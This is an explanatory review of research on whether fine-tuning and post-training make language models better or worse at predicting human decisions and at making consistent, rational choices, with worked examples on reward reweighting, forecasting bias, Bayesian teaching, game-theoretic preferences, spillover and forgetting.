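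The word "norm" also covers both equilibrium play and the behaviour human raters approve of, which can conflict. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, but a person rating an assistant's answers would probably prefer it to cooperate. Shapira and colleagues measure the shift against equilibrium but attribute it to raters' approval of cooperative and fair answers. Those preferences cannot explain a move towards equilibrium in games where the equilibrium is selfish.

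### How a reward changes probabilities

The mechanism they propose is the reweighting of answers by reward, which the previous section introduced. In this kind of training, the developer looks for new probabilities q(y) that make the following as large as possible:

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, p(y). β is again the strength of the penalty.

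To see why the earlier formula gives the best q, write it in full as

q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the first expression turns it into

β ln Z − β Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/q*(y))

Only the second term depends on q. Its sum is another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*. So q* is the best solution. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets q* as the result of Bayesian updating, in which the base model is the prior and the reward is the new evidence.

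Take the earlier choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. Suppose a base model matches people and gives the gamble a probability of 0.20. Training then gives a reward of 1 for the gamble, perhaps because its expected value is higher, and 0 for the sure sum. With β = 0.25, the gamble's weight becomes 0.20 × e⁴, or 10.92, while the weight of the sure sum stays at 0.80. The new probability of the gamble is

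10.92 / (10.92 + 0.80) = 0.93

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of β and scores each result against the human choices.

| β | Probability of the gamble | Negative log-likelihood of the human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 2.16 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | 6.89 |

With a small β, the model puts nearly all its probability on one choice. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that this concentration can be a property of the training objective's optimal solution, in which case better optimisation would not prevent it.

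Training can make a model worse at predicting human choices even when it rewards the option most people choose. If training gave the reward of 1 to the sure sum instead, again with β = 0.25, the model would choose it 99.5% of the time. Its negative log-likelihood would be 1.08, about twice what it was before training, because a fifth of people choose the gamble.

The formula describes an ideal result, and real training may not reach it. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), such results are "only suggestive" of what happens in practice, where developers may stop training early instead of relying on an explicit penalty. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent methods for training reasoning models leave out the KL penalty so the model can move further from where it started. The formula does not apply to those methods.

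It also limits what the mechanism can explain. For a choice between accepting and rejecting, the formula becomes

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + d/β

where p and q are the old and new probabilities of accepting and d is the extra reward for accepting. If d is the same for every offer, all the predictions rise together and their order stays the same. The offer that the base model thought most likely to succeed is still the most likely one. A general preference for agreement could therefore make a model too optimistic about acceptance, but it would not normally reduce Llama's correlation in bargaining from 0.45 to −0.03. For that, the reward would have to vary between offers in a way that goes against people's decisions. Shapira and colleagues did not measure rewards in these games, so the formula shows how a normative bias could arise without showing that it did.

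### Could post-training simply damage the model?

Shapira and colleagues argue that a general loss of abilities, known as catastrophic forgetting, cannot explain their results. Such a loss should make a model worse at every task, but post-trained models did better on one-shot games and lotteries.

The argument rules out uniform damage alone, but not uniform damage combined with a gain on some tasks. Suppose post-training lowers every correlation by 0.1 but also helps the model understand lottery questions, which raises its correlation on those by 0.3. Its correlation would then rise by a net 0.2 on lotteries and fall by 0.1 on everything else. Llama's large improvement on lotteries, which Qwen2.5 72B did not share, makes such a gain plausible.

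Instruction tuning can also damage some abilities more than others. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested how well models adjust their predictions to new information in the prompt, such as one person's earlier survey answers. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, using whichever of three prompt formats worked best for each tuned version. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what the tuning is for.

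The same models kept their general abilities. On eight general capability tests, also given with worked examples in the prompt, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may give models strong expectations that a few examples cannot overcome, though they did not test this.

This offers another explanation for the games, one that does not require a normative bias. In the first round there is no record of play, so a post-trained model can use its general understanding of the situation. From the second round on, a good prediction depends on what these two players have already done. If post-training weakens the use of such evidence, base models should begin to predict better than post-trained models at that point, and they did. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found something similar when six models played rock-paper-scissors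 and the prisoner's dilemma themselves. The models adapted to changes more slowly than people did, though the study did not compare them with base models.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving both models a late-round decision with another pair's history in place of the real one. The base models' lead should mostly disappear if it comes from using the record, but much of it should remain if post-trained models predict worse because they expect fair or textbook play. Shapira and colleagues tried a prompt without the players' dialogue, but at most five pairs passed the filters.

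### Correlation and likelihood can disagree

Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models fit human behavior in Psych-201 less well in every domain, including risky choice. Shapira and colleagues found that it usually improved predictions of people's lottery choices. The results may differ partly because Binz and colleagues scored models by negative log-likelihood, while Shapira and colleagues used correlation, which ignores how extreme the predictions are.

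Suppose 30%, 50% and 70% of people choose the riskier option in three lotteries. One model predicts close to 50% for all three and reverses the order of the first two by a small margin. Another gets the order right but exaggerates the differences.

| | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 | Lottery 3 | Correlation | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 50% | 70% | | |
| Cautious model | 50% | 45% | 55% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
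| Confident model | 2% | 50% | 98% | 1.00 | 1.02 |

If post-training makes models better at ordering lotteries but far too certain, they would score higher on correlation and lower on likelihood. Both studies' findings could then be true of the same models.

This can't be the whole explanation, because base models also scored higher on accuracy, which does not penalise overconfidence either. The prompts are another likely cause. Most predictions in Psych-201 come after a record of the participant's earlier choices, as in the later rounds of the strategic games, but the lottery prompts had no such record. The choice of models may matter too, since Qwen, one of the three families in the Psych-201 comparison, mostly did not show the reversal on lotteries.

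How researchers obtain predictions can also affect the comparison between base and post-trained models. On SimBench, Hu and colleagues had post-trained models state percentages because reading their token probabilities worked much worse, with many scores far below zero. Shapira and colleagues used token probabilities for both kinds of model. Stated percentages might have helped the post-trained models in the long games, but their study did not test this.

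Correlation is still a reasonable guide for some uses. A company that wants to know which of five offers customers are most likely to accept needs only a correct ranking, but to simulate those customers, it would also need the correct proportion who accept each offer.

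## Training models on rational answers

Prompts that told models to be rational did little to remove their biases, so some researchers change the models' weights instead. They calculate what a rational person would answer, then train a model on those answers with supervised fine-tuning. Centaur was trained the same way, but on human choices.

Someone has to decide which answers are rational. This is simple for numbers generated by a known formula, but much harder for stock prices or moral choices.

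### Forecasts that follow the latest value

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tried to correct extrapolation bias, the tendency to expect recent changes to continue more than they do. They used series with persistence ρ and random shocks, like those in Bini and colleagues' forecasting experiment.

Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the latest values are −8, 5, −3 and 30. On average, a fifth of each value carries over to the next, so the best forecast is 0.2 × 30, or 6. Someone who extrapolates from the jump might forecast 20.

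The researchers measured the bias by comparing two forecasts of the same value. In each round, the forecaster predicts the next value and the one after it. Suppose that before seeing the 30, the forecaster expected the value after it to be 0, and now expects it to be 20. The revision is +20. If the value turns out to be 6, the forecast error is 6 − 20, or −14. The researchers fitted the equation

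error = a + b × revision

to many such pairs. A negative b means that revisions tend to go too far. For a rational forecaster b is zero, because information the forecaster has already used properly cannot predict the error.

The open model Qwen3-32B overreacted most to the least persistent series, as people do. Its b was −0.456 when ρ was 0 and −0.260 when ρ was 1. Adding a warning about extrapolation bias to the prompt reduced the model's overreaction but did not remove it.

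Gao and colleagues generated 128 new series for each of six values of ρ, for a total of about 30,000 training examples. Each example paired the 40 latest values with the rational forecast, which is the average of what could come next. For the series above, the target would be 6 even if the next value was −15. They trained a low-rank adapter on these examples and stopped when its forecasts for a separate set of series no longer improved. The training cost a few hundred dollars.

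Afterwards, b was between −0.073 and −0.003 and was not statistically significant for any value of ρ. The spread of the forecasts is a simpler check. The shocks had a standard deviation of 20, so for ρ below 1, rational forecasts of the next value have a standard deviation of 20ρ/√(1 − ρ²).

| Persistence (ρ) | Spread of rational forecasts | Original model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
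| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

When ρ was 0, past values did not help predict future ones, yet the original model's forecasts varied almost as much as the series itself. After tuning, the spread of the model's forecasts was close to that of rational forecasts at every level of ρ.

Its forecasts two steps ahead were much worse. When ρ was 0, half of them were above 10, although the right answer was always 0. These errors also distort b. Each revision is the difference between a new one-step forecast and an old two-step forecast, so random errors in the old forecast make the revisions vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome, which pushes b towards zero. The correction therefore worked well for the next value, but it was less complete than b suggests.

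### Stock returns

In a second test, the model saw twelve months of returns for a stock in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, without the stock's name or any dates, and predicted the next month's return. Nobody knows the rational forecast for a stock, so Gao and colleagues trained the model on the actual next-month returns. They used data from 2001 to 2011 for training, 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and 2016 to 2024 for the test.

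| | Original model's forecasts | Tuned model's forecasts | Actual returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change when last month's return was 10 points higher | +3.9 points | −1.2 points | −0.5 points |
| Average for the next month | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |

The original model predicted that stocks which had just done well would keep doing well, but they did slightly worse than others. The tuned model predicted a reversal more than twice as large as the actual one.

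The tuned model was also far too optimistic. Its forecast return of 2.9% a month compounds to about 41% a year, while the actual average was 14%. Gao and colleagues do not discuss this error. Their main regression compares stocks within the same month, so it cannot detect a mistake that raises every forecast equally.

The tuned forecasts were still better for choosing between stocks. When the original model's forecast for a stock was 1 point higher, the stock returned 0.07 points less on average. With the tuned model, it returned 0.14 points more. If the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, it would return 1 point more. The tuned forecasts explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns.

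The training target may be part of the cause. Monthly returns are noisy, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. Fine-tuning on them teaches a model how likely different returns are, but at temperature 0 the model gives the most probable answer, which need not be the average. The reversal may also have been stronger in the training years.

### Learning from an ideal reasoner's guesses

A correct answer can be a poor training target if nobody could have known it in advance. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compares training on correct answers with training on the guesses of an ideal reasoner.

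The models acted as flight-booking assistants. In each of five rounds, the assistant saw three flights, recommended one and then learned which one the user wanted. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each simulated user gave each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where a negative weight meant a preference for low values, and picked the flight with the highest weighted sum. The researchers used all 5⁴ combinations of weights except the one for a user who is indifferent to everything, which left 624 users.

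The ideal reasoner, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 simulated users as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after every choice. The users never make mistakes, so it can rule out everyone who would have chosen differently. It then averages the weights of the remaining users and recommends the flight that scores best. This is often the wrong flight in early rounds, when many users are still possible.

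The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the right flight, and another on conversations with the Bayesian Assistant. They used 6,240 conversations for each copy. The table shows how often the models chose the right flight from new sets of three after five rounds.

| Model | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
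|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Random guessing would score 33%. People who played the assistant scored 47%, and the Bayesian Assistant scored 81%. Models trained on guesses that were often wrong did better than models trained only on correct answers.

Training on the right answer probably works less well than training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses because the right answer depends on information the model does not have. In the first round, the model knows nothing about the user, so training on the right answer rewards lucky guesses and penalises equally sensible unlucky ones. The Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on information the model can also see. Gao and colleagues' forecasting targets had much the same advantage, unlike their stock returns. Luck should matter less as the number of examples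 grows, but Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added more.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) trained simple decoders to read these models' beliefs about the user from their internal activity, mainly in the Gemma versions. They then put those beliefs into the Bayesian Assistant's formula. The table shows how often the resulting recommendations matched the Bayesian Assistant's own.

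| | Model's own recommendations | Formula applied to the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 84% | 86% |
| Trained on correct answers | 69% | 78% |

The model trained on correct answers had less accurate beliefs than the model trained on Bayesian guesses, and it used them less. The researchers confirmed the second point by inserting a different belief, such as a preference for low prices, into each model's internal activity and checking whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should. The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 77% and the other scored 52%, with chance at about 50%. Tsvilodub and colleagues still don't consider the better model a genuine Bayesian reasoner, partly because the inserted beliefs did not fully control its answers.

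Under Bayes' rule, the order in which evidence arrives should not affect the final belief. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this form of rational consistency directly by shuffling the first four rounds. They found no significant change in how often either tuned model agreed with the Bayesian Assistant, though individual answers could have changed without affecting the overall rate.

Qiu and colleagues asked the models what the user liked and worked out which flight those stated beliefs implied. The original models recommended that flight less than half the time. For Gemma and Llama, beliefs and recommendations matched more often after Bayesian teaching than after training on correct answers. Qwen's recommendations improved, but its stated beliefs did not.

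The method depends on having a good teacher. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), some student models learned from an ordinary Llama model instead of a Bayesian model. These students had the lowest prediction error because their teacher was so predictable, but that teacher succeeded in only 0.2% of attempts at one task and 7.8% at the other. A low training loss shows that a model has copied its teacher well, but not that the teacher was rational.

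### Transfer to hotels, shopping and real people

Qiu and colleagues trained models only on flights, but the models also got better at recommending hotels and real products from an online shop. Gemma's accuracy on hotels was 37% originally, 53% after training on correct answers and 66% after training on Bayesian guesses. For shopping, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. This transfer is useful because real products have too many features for anyone to write down an exact Bayesian solution.

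The gains were less clear when 500 real people chose the flights. The models trained on Bayesian guesses beat those trained on correct answers, but beat the original models only in some model families. The original models did well from the start because many people want similar things. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* mentions the rule of thumb that everyone wants the cheapest option, which is a good guide to real people but a poor one to simulated users, who are as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones.

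People also made choices that contradicted the preferences they had stated. A single careless choice can make the Bayesian Assistant permanently rule out a person's true preferences. With real people, it did worse than the language models trained on its answers. The rule in Jern and colleagues' candy experiment, which allows for some mistakes, would avoid this problem. An adviser can therefore need an accurate understanding of the mistakes people make to reason well about what they want.

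### Training on explicit preferences

Preferences can't be checked against outcomes the way forecasts can. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to follow two sets of preferences, one self-interested and one moral.

They first tested the original model on three games:

- In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees whether the first cooperated before choosing.
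- In a trust game, the first player can invest money, which then grows, and the second player either returns part of it or keeps it all.
- In an ultimatum game, the first player proposes an equal or unequal split of 100 points. If the second player rejects an unequal split, both get 10.

As first player in six versions of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 94% to 100% of the time, while people cooperated 18% to 43% of the time. The payoffs hardly affected GPT-4o's choices. Describing the desired preferences in the prompt did not produce consistent behaviour.

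Let V(x, y) be the average payoff from playing strategy x against someone who plays y, with an equal chance of going first or second. If ŷ is what the agent expects the other player to do, the self-interested agent maximises

U(x) = V(x, ŷ)

and the moral agent maximises

U(x) = (1 − κ) V(x, ŷ) + κ V(x, x)

The second term is the payoff the agent would get if the other player used the same strategy. It represents the philosopher Immanuel Kant's idea that people should follow only rules they could want everyone to follow. The number κ sets how much this term counts, and Lu and colleagues chose 0.5.

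For example, suppose each player gets 65 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 90 and the other gets 10. Lu and colleagues took the agents' expectations from an experiment with 112 people, who cooperated 33% of the time when going first, 28% after the other player had cooperated and 11% after the other had defected. The table shows three of the eight possible strategies.

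| Strategy | Against the expected player | Against a copy of itself | Moral score (κ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 39.3 | 25 | 32.2 |
| Cooperate when going first, defect when going second | 35.9 | 50 | 43.0 |
| Cooperate unless the other player has defected | 31.8 | 65 | 48.4 |

The self-interested agent should always defect, and the moral agent should cooperate unless the other player has defected. Both agents have the same expectations about the other player's behaviour. The training uses human data as evidence about opponents, not as behaviour to copy.

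The researchers trained each agent on only 400 examples, all from the prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs. Each example included the calculation as well as the answer. In 80% of them, the right answer for the agent differed from the right answer for an agent with other preferences, such as altruism.

The next table shows how often people and models made each choice. It includes o3-mini, a small reasoning model that had no special training for these games.

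| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% | 1% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: return cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% | 1% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Trust game: invest | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Trust game: return money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% | 0% |
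| Ultimatum game: propose an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% | 100% |

The training clearly changed GPT-4o's behaviour. The self-interested agent stopped returning cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, while the moral agent usually continued to.

But the self-interested agent always cooperated when it went first, even in the example above. Based on the expectations in its own output, defecting there would have earned it about 56 points and cooperating only 36. Lu and colleagues suggest that they caused this error by including many training examples in which cooperating first was the best choice. If so, the agent learned to repeat a common answer from the training set instead of calculating the best choice.

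### Where the preferences did not transfer

The limits of this training are clearest in the ultimatum game. Accepting an unequal split always earns more points than rejecting it, yet the self-interested agent accepted 20 points instead of 10 only 14% of the time, and never accepted 15. The original GPT-4o accepted these offers much more often. The moral formula also favours accepting every offer, so training moved both agents away from their own standards in this game.

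Without fine-tuning, o3-mini and the similar model o4-mini followed self-interest almost perfectly. The answer format may partly explain this. Lu and colleagues limited GPT-4o's answers to 20 characters, and they say they tested the tuned agents under the same conditions. If so, the tuned agents had no room for the calculations they had learned to write, whereas reasoning models calculate before they answer. Nobody has tested the tuned agents with and without this limit.

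The agents also answered questions about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. They rated, from 0 to 100, their willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives. The self-interested agent's rating was 88 when the scenario had it riding with a coworker and 20 when it was riding with a family member. The moral agent's ratings were 67 and 66, respectively.

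Lu and colleagues interpret the drop to 20 as self-interest. But the self-interested formula counts only the agent's own payoff, and the agent was a passenger in both cases, so its companion should not affect its answer. A self-interested passenger should also want a car that protects its passengers, but this agent's willingness to buy one was close to zero. The training therefore affected answers in an unrelated setting, but not in the way the formula predicts.

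### What the corrections cost

Lu and colleagues found that the tuned model did no worse than GPT-4o on the general tests they ran. Its accuracy on short factual questions was 37%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. It also relied less on social stereotypes, resisted harmful requests better and refused fewer harmless ones. The researchers don't explain why training on a few hundred games would improve these abilities, and none of the tests involved mathematics or long tasks.

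Gao and colleagues say their adapter preserves general language ability because the original weights stay fixed, but they did not test this. Fixed weights do not guarantee it, because the adapter affects every answer the model gives while it is attached. Removing the adapter would restore the original model but also remove the correction.

None of these studies measured how well the tuned models predict human responses. Gao and colleagues' correction must have made the model's forecasts less human-like in at least one respect, since people overreact in the same way as the original model. As a rough comparison for the games, the average difference from people across the seven choices in the table was 43 percentage points for GPT-4o, 38 for the self-interested agent, 47 for the moral agent and 29 for o3-mini.

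o3-mini, the most self-interested model, was also the closest to people on average, because GPT-4o always cooperated, which was neither human-like nor self-interested. But o3-mini is still not a good stand-in for people. It almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where nearly a third of people did, so its negative log-likelihood would probably be poor.

### Choosing the standard

In each study, the researchers decided what counted as rational. For the random series, the formula that generated the numbers largely determined the rational answer. For the flight task, the researchers also had to choose the starting beliefs, because Bayes' rule only specifies how to update them. Treating all 624 users as equally likely is coherent, but it ignores that most people prefer to pay less.

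Consistency constrains preferences even less. Lu and colleagues call their self-interested agent "rational", but the moral agent also ranks every strategy by a single number, so its preferences are just as transitive. In the example above, if κ is below about 0.12, the best strategy is to defect every time, and if κ is above about 0.22, it is to cooperate unless the other player has defected. Transitivity gives no reason to prefer one value of κ to another, so the people who build or use the agent have to decide how much weight morality should get.

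The moral formula can also conflict with the independence axiom, under which someone who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to tossing a coin between them. Suppose two people each choose left or right, and both get 1 point if their choices differ. When κ is 0.5, a moral agent who expects the other person to choose at random gives left and right 0.25 each, because a copy of itself would make the same choice and earn nothing. It gives tossing a coin 0.5, because two people who toss coins differ half the time. Whether this makes the agent irrational depends on whether one accepts the axiom for moral choices.

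Even people who agree on the formula may disagree about whose interests it should include. Lu and colleagues had pairs of identical agents set prices for competing products. Self-interested sellers in a single round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93.

| Prices charged | GPT-4o | Self-interested agents | Moral agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stressing long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
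| Prompt stressing competition | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

Lu and colleagues describe the moral agents' low prices as consistent with Kantian preferences. But if the payoffs in their moral formula are the sellers' profits, following it leads to higher prices than self-interest does. When both sellers charge the same price, each earns most at the monopoly price, so a seller who gives weight to what would happen if both charged the same will charge more. With κ at 0.5, two moral sellers in a single round would charge about 1.71. Low prices are the moral choice only if customers' interests also count, and the formula doesn't include them.

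## Whether one model can be both human-like and consistent

Researchers who measure how human-like a model is rarely test whether it is also consistent, and few who train models on rational answers check whether the models still resemble people. The table compares the main experiments.

| Study | What the researchers changed or compared | Measure of human-likeness | Test of consistency | What got worse |
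|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Added half of a person's record to the prompt | Distance between the model's decisions and the person's | None | Inventory orders moved away from the best quantity |
| Binz and colleagues, Centaur | Fine-tuned a base model on ten million human choices | Negative log-likelihood | None | Nothing significant on six benchmarks |
| Binz and colleagues, post-training | Compared base and post-trained models | Negative log-likelihood | None | Fit to human responses |
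| *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* | Compared base and post-trained models | Correlation with human decisions | None, only closeness to equilibrium | Predictions in games with several rounds |
| Liu and colleagues | Asked for step-by-step reasoning | Correlation with human choices, squared error | None, only closeness to expected value | Squared error, in three of the four models tested both ways |
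| Gao and colleagues | Fine-tuned on rational forecasts | None | Whether revisions of forecasts predict errors | The average level of stock forecasts |
| Qiu and colleagues | Fine-tuned on an ideal reasoner's guesses | None | Whether recommendations match stated beliefs | Nothing reported |
| Lu and colleagues | Fine-tuned on choices that follow a formula | None | Whether choices in new games follow the formula | Choices in the ultimatum game |

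None of these teams measured both a model's human-likeness and its consistency. Liu and colleagues came close by comparing predictions with expected value, but following expected value is not the same as being consistent. The experiments show losses in human-likeness or in consistency, but not how much of one a model must give up to gain the other.

### The argument for a trade-off

The argument that human data make a model less useful has four premises:

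1. Human data contain inconsistent choices.
2. A model that fits the data reproduces those choices.
3. It also makes such choices when the user wants rational ones.
4. This makes it less useful.

Human choices are inconsistent, as Kahneman and Tversky's two questions show. A model can learn inconsistency even from people who are each consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that fits each question separately and always gives its most probable answer will reproduce this cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century.

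The problem goes away when the model has a record of one person's choices. In this group, anyone who picks A over B and B over C must have the ranking A, B, C, so a good model will predict that they pick A over C. Centaur's input includes a person's whole session, so it could be more consistent within a session than across separate questions.

There is good evidence that fitted models reproduce human errors in familiar tasks. Da Pelo and colleagues, who criticize Centaur, still write that it "replicates the structure of human suboptimal behaviour" in the two-step task.

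The evidence is weaker for unfamiliar tasks. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models, with 135 million to 14 billion weights, on Psych-101. All fourteen predicted new participants in the training experiments better than Qwen3-14B, the best model without this training. In eighteen experiments outside the training data, only three beat it. Training on human choices therefore teaches a model much more about how people behave in particular experiments than about how they behave in general. This makes such models less useful for simulating people, but it also suggests that human errors may stay in the tasks where the model learned them.

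Oh and Gobet also tested whether such models just continue a person's pattern of key presses. They kept the choices in the prompt but replaced the feedback and what the person saw with generic placeholders. This removed about 76% of the benefit of training and left the predictions worse than chance. The models therefore use the content of a task, which partly answers critics who suspected that Centaur relies on shortcuts.

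The least supported premise is that a model makes human errors when the user wants rational answers. The best evidence for it comes from the auction, where including a person's record in the prompt pulled models towards that person's prices even when the models had to maximise profit. But the record in the prompt caused this effect, which ends when the record is removed.

The closest evidence on fine-tuning comes from *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, in which the researchers told Centaur to always answer J, but it kept predicting what the participants really chose. A model that put human habits above a direct order would be a bad adviser. But Centaur could also see the participants' earlier choices, so a better test would give the order, or a request for advice, without showing those choices. Centaur's stable scores on general benchmarks also count against the premise, although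 those benchmarks don't test consistency.

Human errors reduce usefulness more in some tasks than in others. In the auction, people earned almost as much as GPT-4o, although their prices varied more. In the inventory problem, ordering too close to average demand cost students little when stock was cheap but more than half of their expected profit when it was expensive. A developer therefore needs to know how much harm an error does in the intended use, as well as how often the model makes it.

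### Direct conflict

A model can lose consistency or human-likeness because the two aims conflict directly, because one kind of training also changes its other answers, or because it forgets skills it learned earlier. These causes need different remedies.

The aims of being human-like and being consistent conflict when the same prompt has to serve both. Someone who types two gambles and asks "Which would you choose?" may want a typical human answer or good advice. The model has only one probability distribution over answers to that prompt, so if people usually choose badly between those gambles, it can't both match their choices and give good advice.

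Kahneman and Tversky's questions show how large the forced loss is. Suppose a model plays one consistent person in each conversation, and a share s of these people are cautious. The cautious ones take the sure 3,000 in the first question and the 25% chance of 3,000 in the second. Real people chose these options 80% and 35% of the time. The average negative log-likelihood over the two questions is

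−½ [(0.80 + 0.35) ln s + (0.20 + 0.65) ln(1 − s)]

The score is lowest, at 0.68, when s is 1.15/2, or 57.5%. A model free to be inconsistent could reach 0.57, so consistency worsens the score by at least 0.11 on this pair of questions. No training method can avoid this if the prompts stay the same.

Consistency leaves room for a mixture of cautious and bold people, so it reduces human-likeness much less than maximising expected value does. A model that took the sure sum only 2% of the time would score 3.13 on the first question alone.

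### Spillover

Spillover happens when training on one kind of behaviour changes answers to other kinds of question. If spillover is strong, a model trained on human gambles might give worse advice about insurance.

Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, studied an extreme case by training models to always pick unhealthy reactions to everyday situations. They had a language model write the situations, such as a friend cancelling plans, each with two healthy and two unhealthy reactions. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, both already post-trained. One version of each model learned from 1,000 examples based on symptoms of depression, and another from 1,000 based on symptoms of paranoia. The models learned only to output an option's number, so the training never rewarded them for writing gloomy or suspicious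 text.

The models' writing changed anyway. When a Llama model trained on healthy reactions was given "I feel" to continue, its most likely next word was "grateful", with a probability of 40%. For the depression-like version, the top words were "tired", "sad" and "nothing".

The next table shows how much probability the Qwen models gave to unhealthy answers on questionnaires designed for people. The last two rows show controls that Milano and Marocco trained on random reactions and on negative reactions unrelated to any diagnosis.

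| Reactions used in training | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 13% | 15% |
| Depression-like | 88% | 26% |
| Paranoia-like | 23% | 92% |
| Random | 32% | 36% |
| Generally negative | 82% | 66% |

The spillover was broad but uneven. Depression-like training had a large effect on answers about depression and a small one on answers about paranoia. Responses to factual prompts, such as "The capital of France is", also changed less than responses to prompts about feelings and other people. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the depression-like and healthy versions of Qwen was 0.10 on factual prompts and 0.23 on the others, where 0 means identical distributions. The gap was smaller for Llama (0.13 and 0.19) and, with ten prompts of each kind, could be due to chance.

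These figures probably overstate the effect of training on ordinary human data. The examples came from a language model and consistently showed unhealthy reactions, whereas real records mix good choices with bad ones. Milano and Marocco also compared these models with models trained on healthy reactions, so some of the difference comes from the healthy training. They did not test consistency, and a model trained on unhealthy reactions could still have transitive preferences and coherent probabilities.

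The random control may be more relevant to human data, because people's choices are noisy. Training on random reactions raised the probability of unhealthy answers on both questionnaires, perhaps because it taught the model to spread its probability more evenly across the answers. If human noise has a similar effect, a model trained on it could become less reliable on unrelated tasks without learning a particular bias. Centaur's benchmark scores show no sign of such a decline.

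Spillover can also be useful. The models that learned to reason about flights in Qiu and colleagues' experiment got better at recommending hotels too.

How far a behaviour spreads depends on the wording of the training examples. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model on maths solutions with the final answer in a box. The model then boxed only 10% of its answers to questions on other subjects. When each training example began with a first-person statement that the final answer always goes in a box, the figure rose to 94.5%. Psych-101 records what people chose but not a general reason for choosing that way, so this result suggests that the habits in it would not spread far. But a sentence unrelated to boxes also raised the figure, to 62.5%, and the researchers could not explain why. It is therefore too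 early to assume that a habit will stay within the subject it was trained on just because the examples give no general reason for it.

### Forgetting

A model can also forget older skills because training on a new task overwrites them. This forgetting has little to do with whether the new data are human or rational. Training a model on recipes could make it forget arithmetic in the same way.

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared nineteen fine-tuned models with the models they came from. The fine-tuned models were better at their specialities of mathematics, coding or nutrition, but scored an average of 33.2 percentage points lower on general skills. One model trained to estimate the nutrients in meals would assign a carbohydrate value to the message "Hello, world!".

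Much of this loss may be avoidable. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to use software tools at different learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and batch sizes (the number of examples in each step), then tested it on older skills such as coding and following instructions. With both set lower, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the older skills. Developers who choose settings only by performance on the new task would pick the version that loses more of the older skills.

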